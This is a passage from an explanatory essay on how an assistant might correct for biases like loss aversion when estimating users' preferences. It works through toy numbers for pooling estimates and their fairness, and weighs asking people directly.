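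Even after people have answered questions, nationality can still improve the estimates for countries far from the worldwide mean. If the mean λ in Elena's country is 0.8 below the worldwide mean, estimates there would still average about 1.43 instead of 1.2, and a typical €20 half hour would count for €14.02 instead of €16.67. A reasonable compromise is to leave nationality out of individual estimates, but to check the average error in each country and ask more questions where it is large.

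Pooling can also treat populations unequally in a less visible way. If unfamiliar tasks raise the error of a single measurement from 1.2 to 1.8 in some population, the weight on that measurement falls from 0.31 to 0.16. Estimates for people there then depend more on the group average and less on their own answers than estimates for people used to such tests. Clearer questions would reduce this inequality, which a different formula could only hide.

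### Correcting nothing and asking

The simplest alternative is to let people decide. The assistant could ask Elena whether she wants to pay €12 for a delivery instead of inferring what half an hour is worth to her. This requires no bias model or demographic data, and it allows for the possibility that she endorses her loss aversion. Maria could likewise refuse a bet without having to explain that her rent is due.

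But a direct question also has a frame. If Elena's loss aversion is an error, half an hour is worth €16.67 to her, yet she will pay at most €13.89 to gain it, so she will turn down a €15 delivery. If the assistant accepts her answer, her loss aversion determines the decision.

*toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests explaining the contradiction to the person and letting them resolve it. The assistant could tell Elena that she wants €20 to give up half an hour but won't pay €15 to gain half an hour, and ask which answer she stands by. Her verdict may depend on how the assistant puts the question, so the post proposes looking at the distribution of verdicts across different explanations. If people who have heard most of the relevant arguments tend to choose one answer, that answer is a strong candidate for what they really want.

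Asking each person suits a few important decisions, such as how much risk to take with savings. Asking about every delivery would be exhausting, and the method favours people who have the time and confidence to argue with an assistant. It is also impractical when a company trains one model on millions of stored comparisons, because the company can no longer ask most of the annotators. It can still leave their answers uncorrected, but that assumes λ is 1 for all of them.
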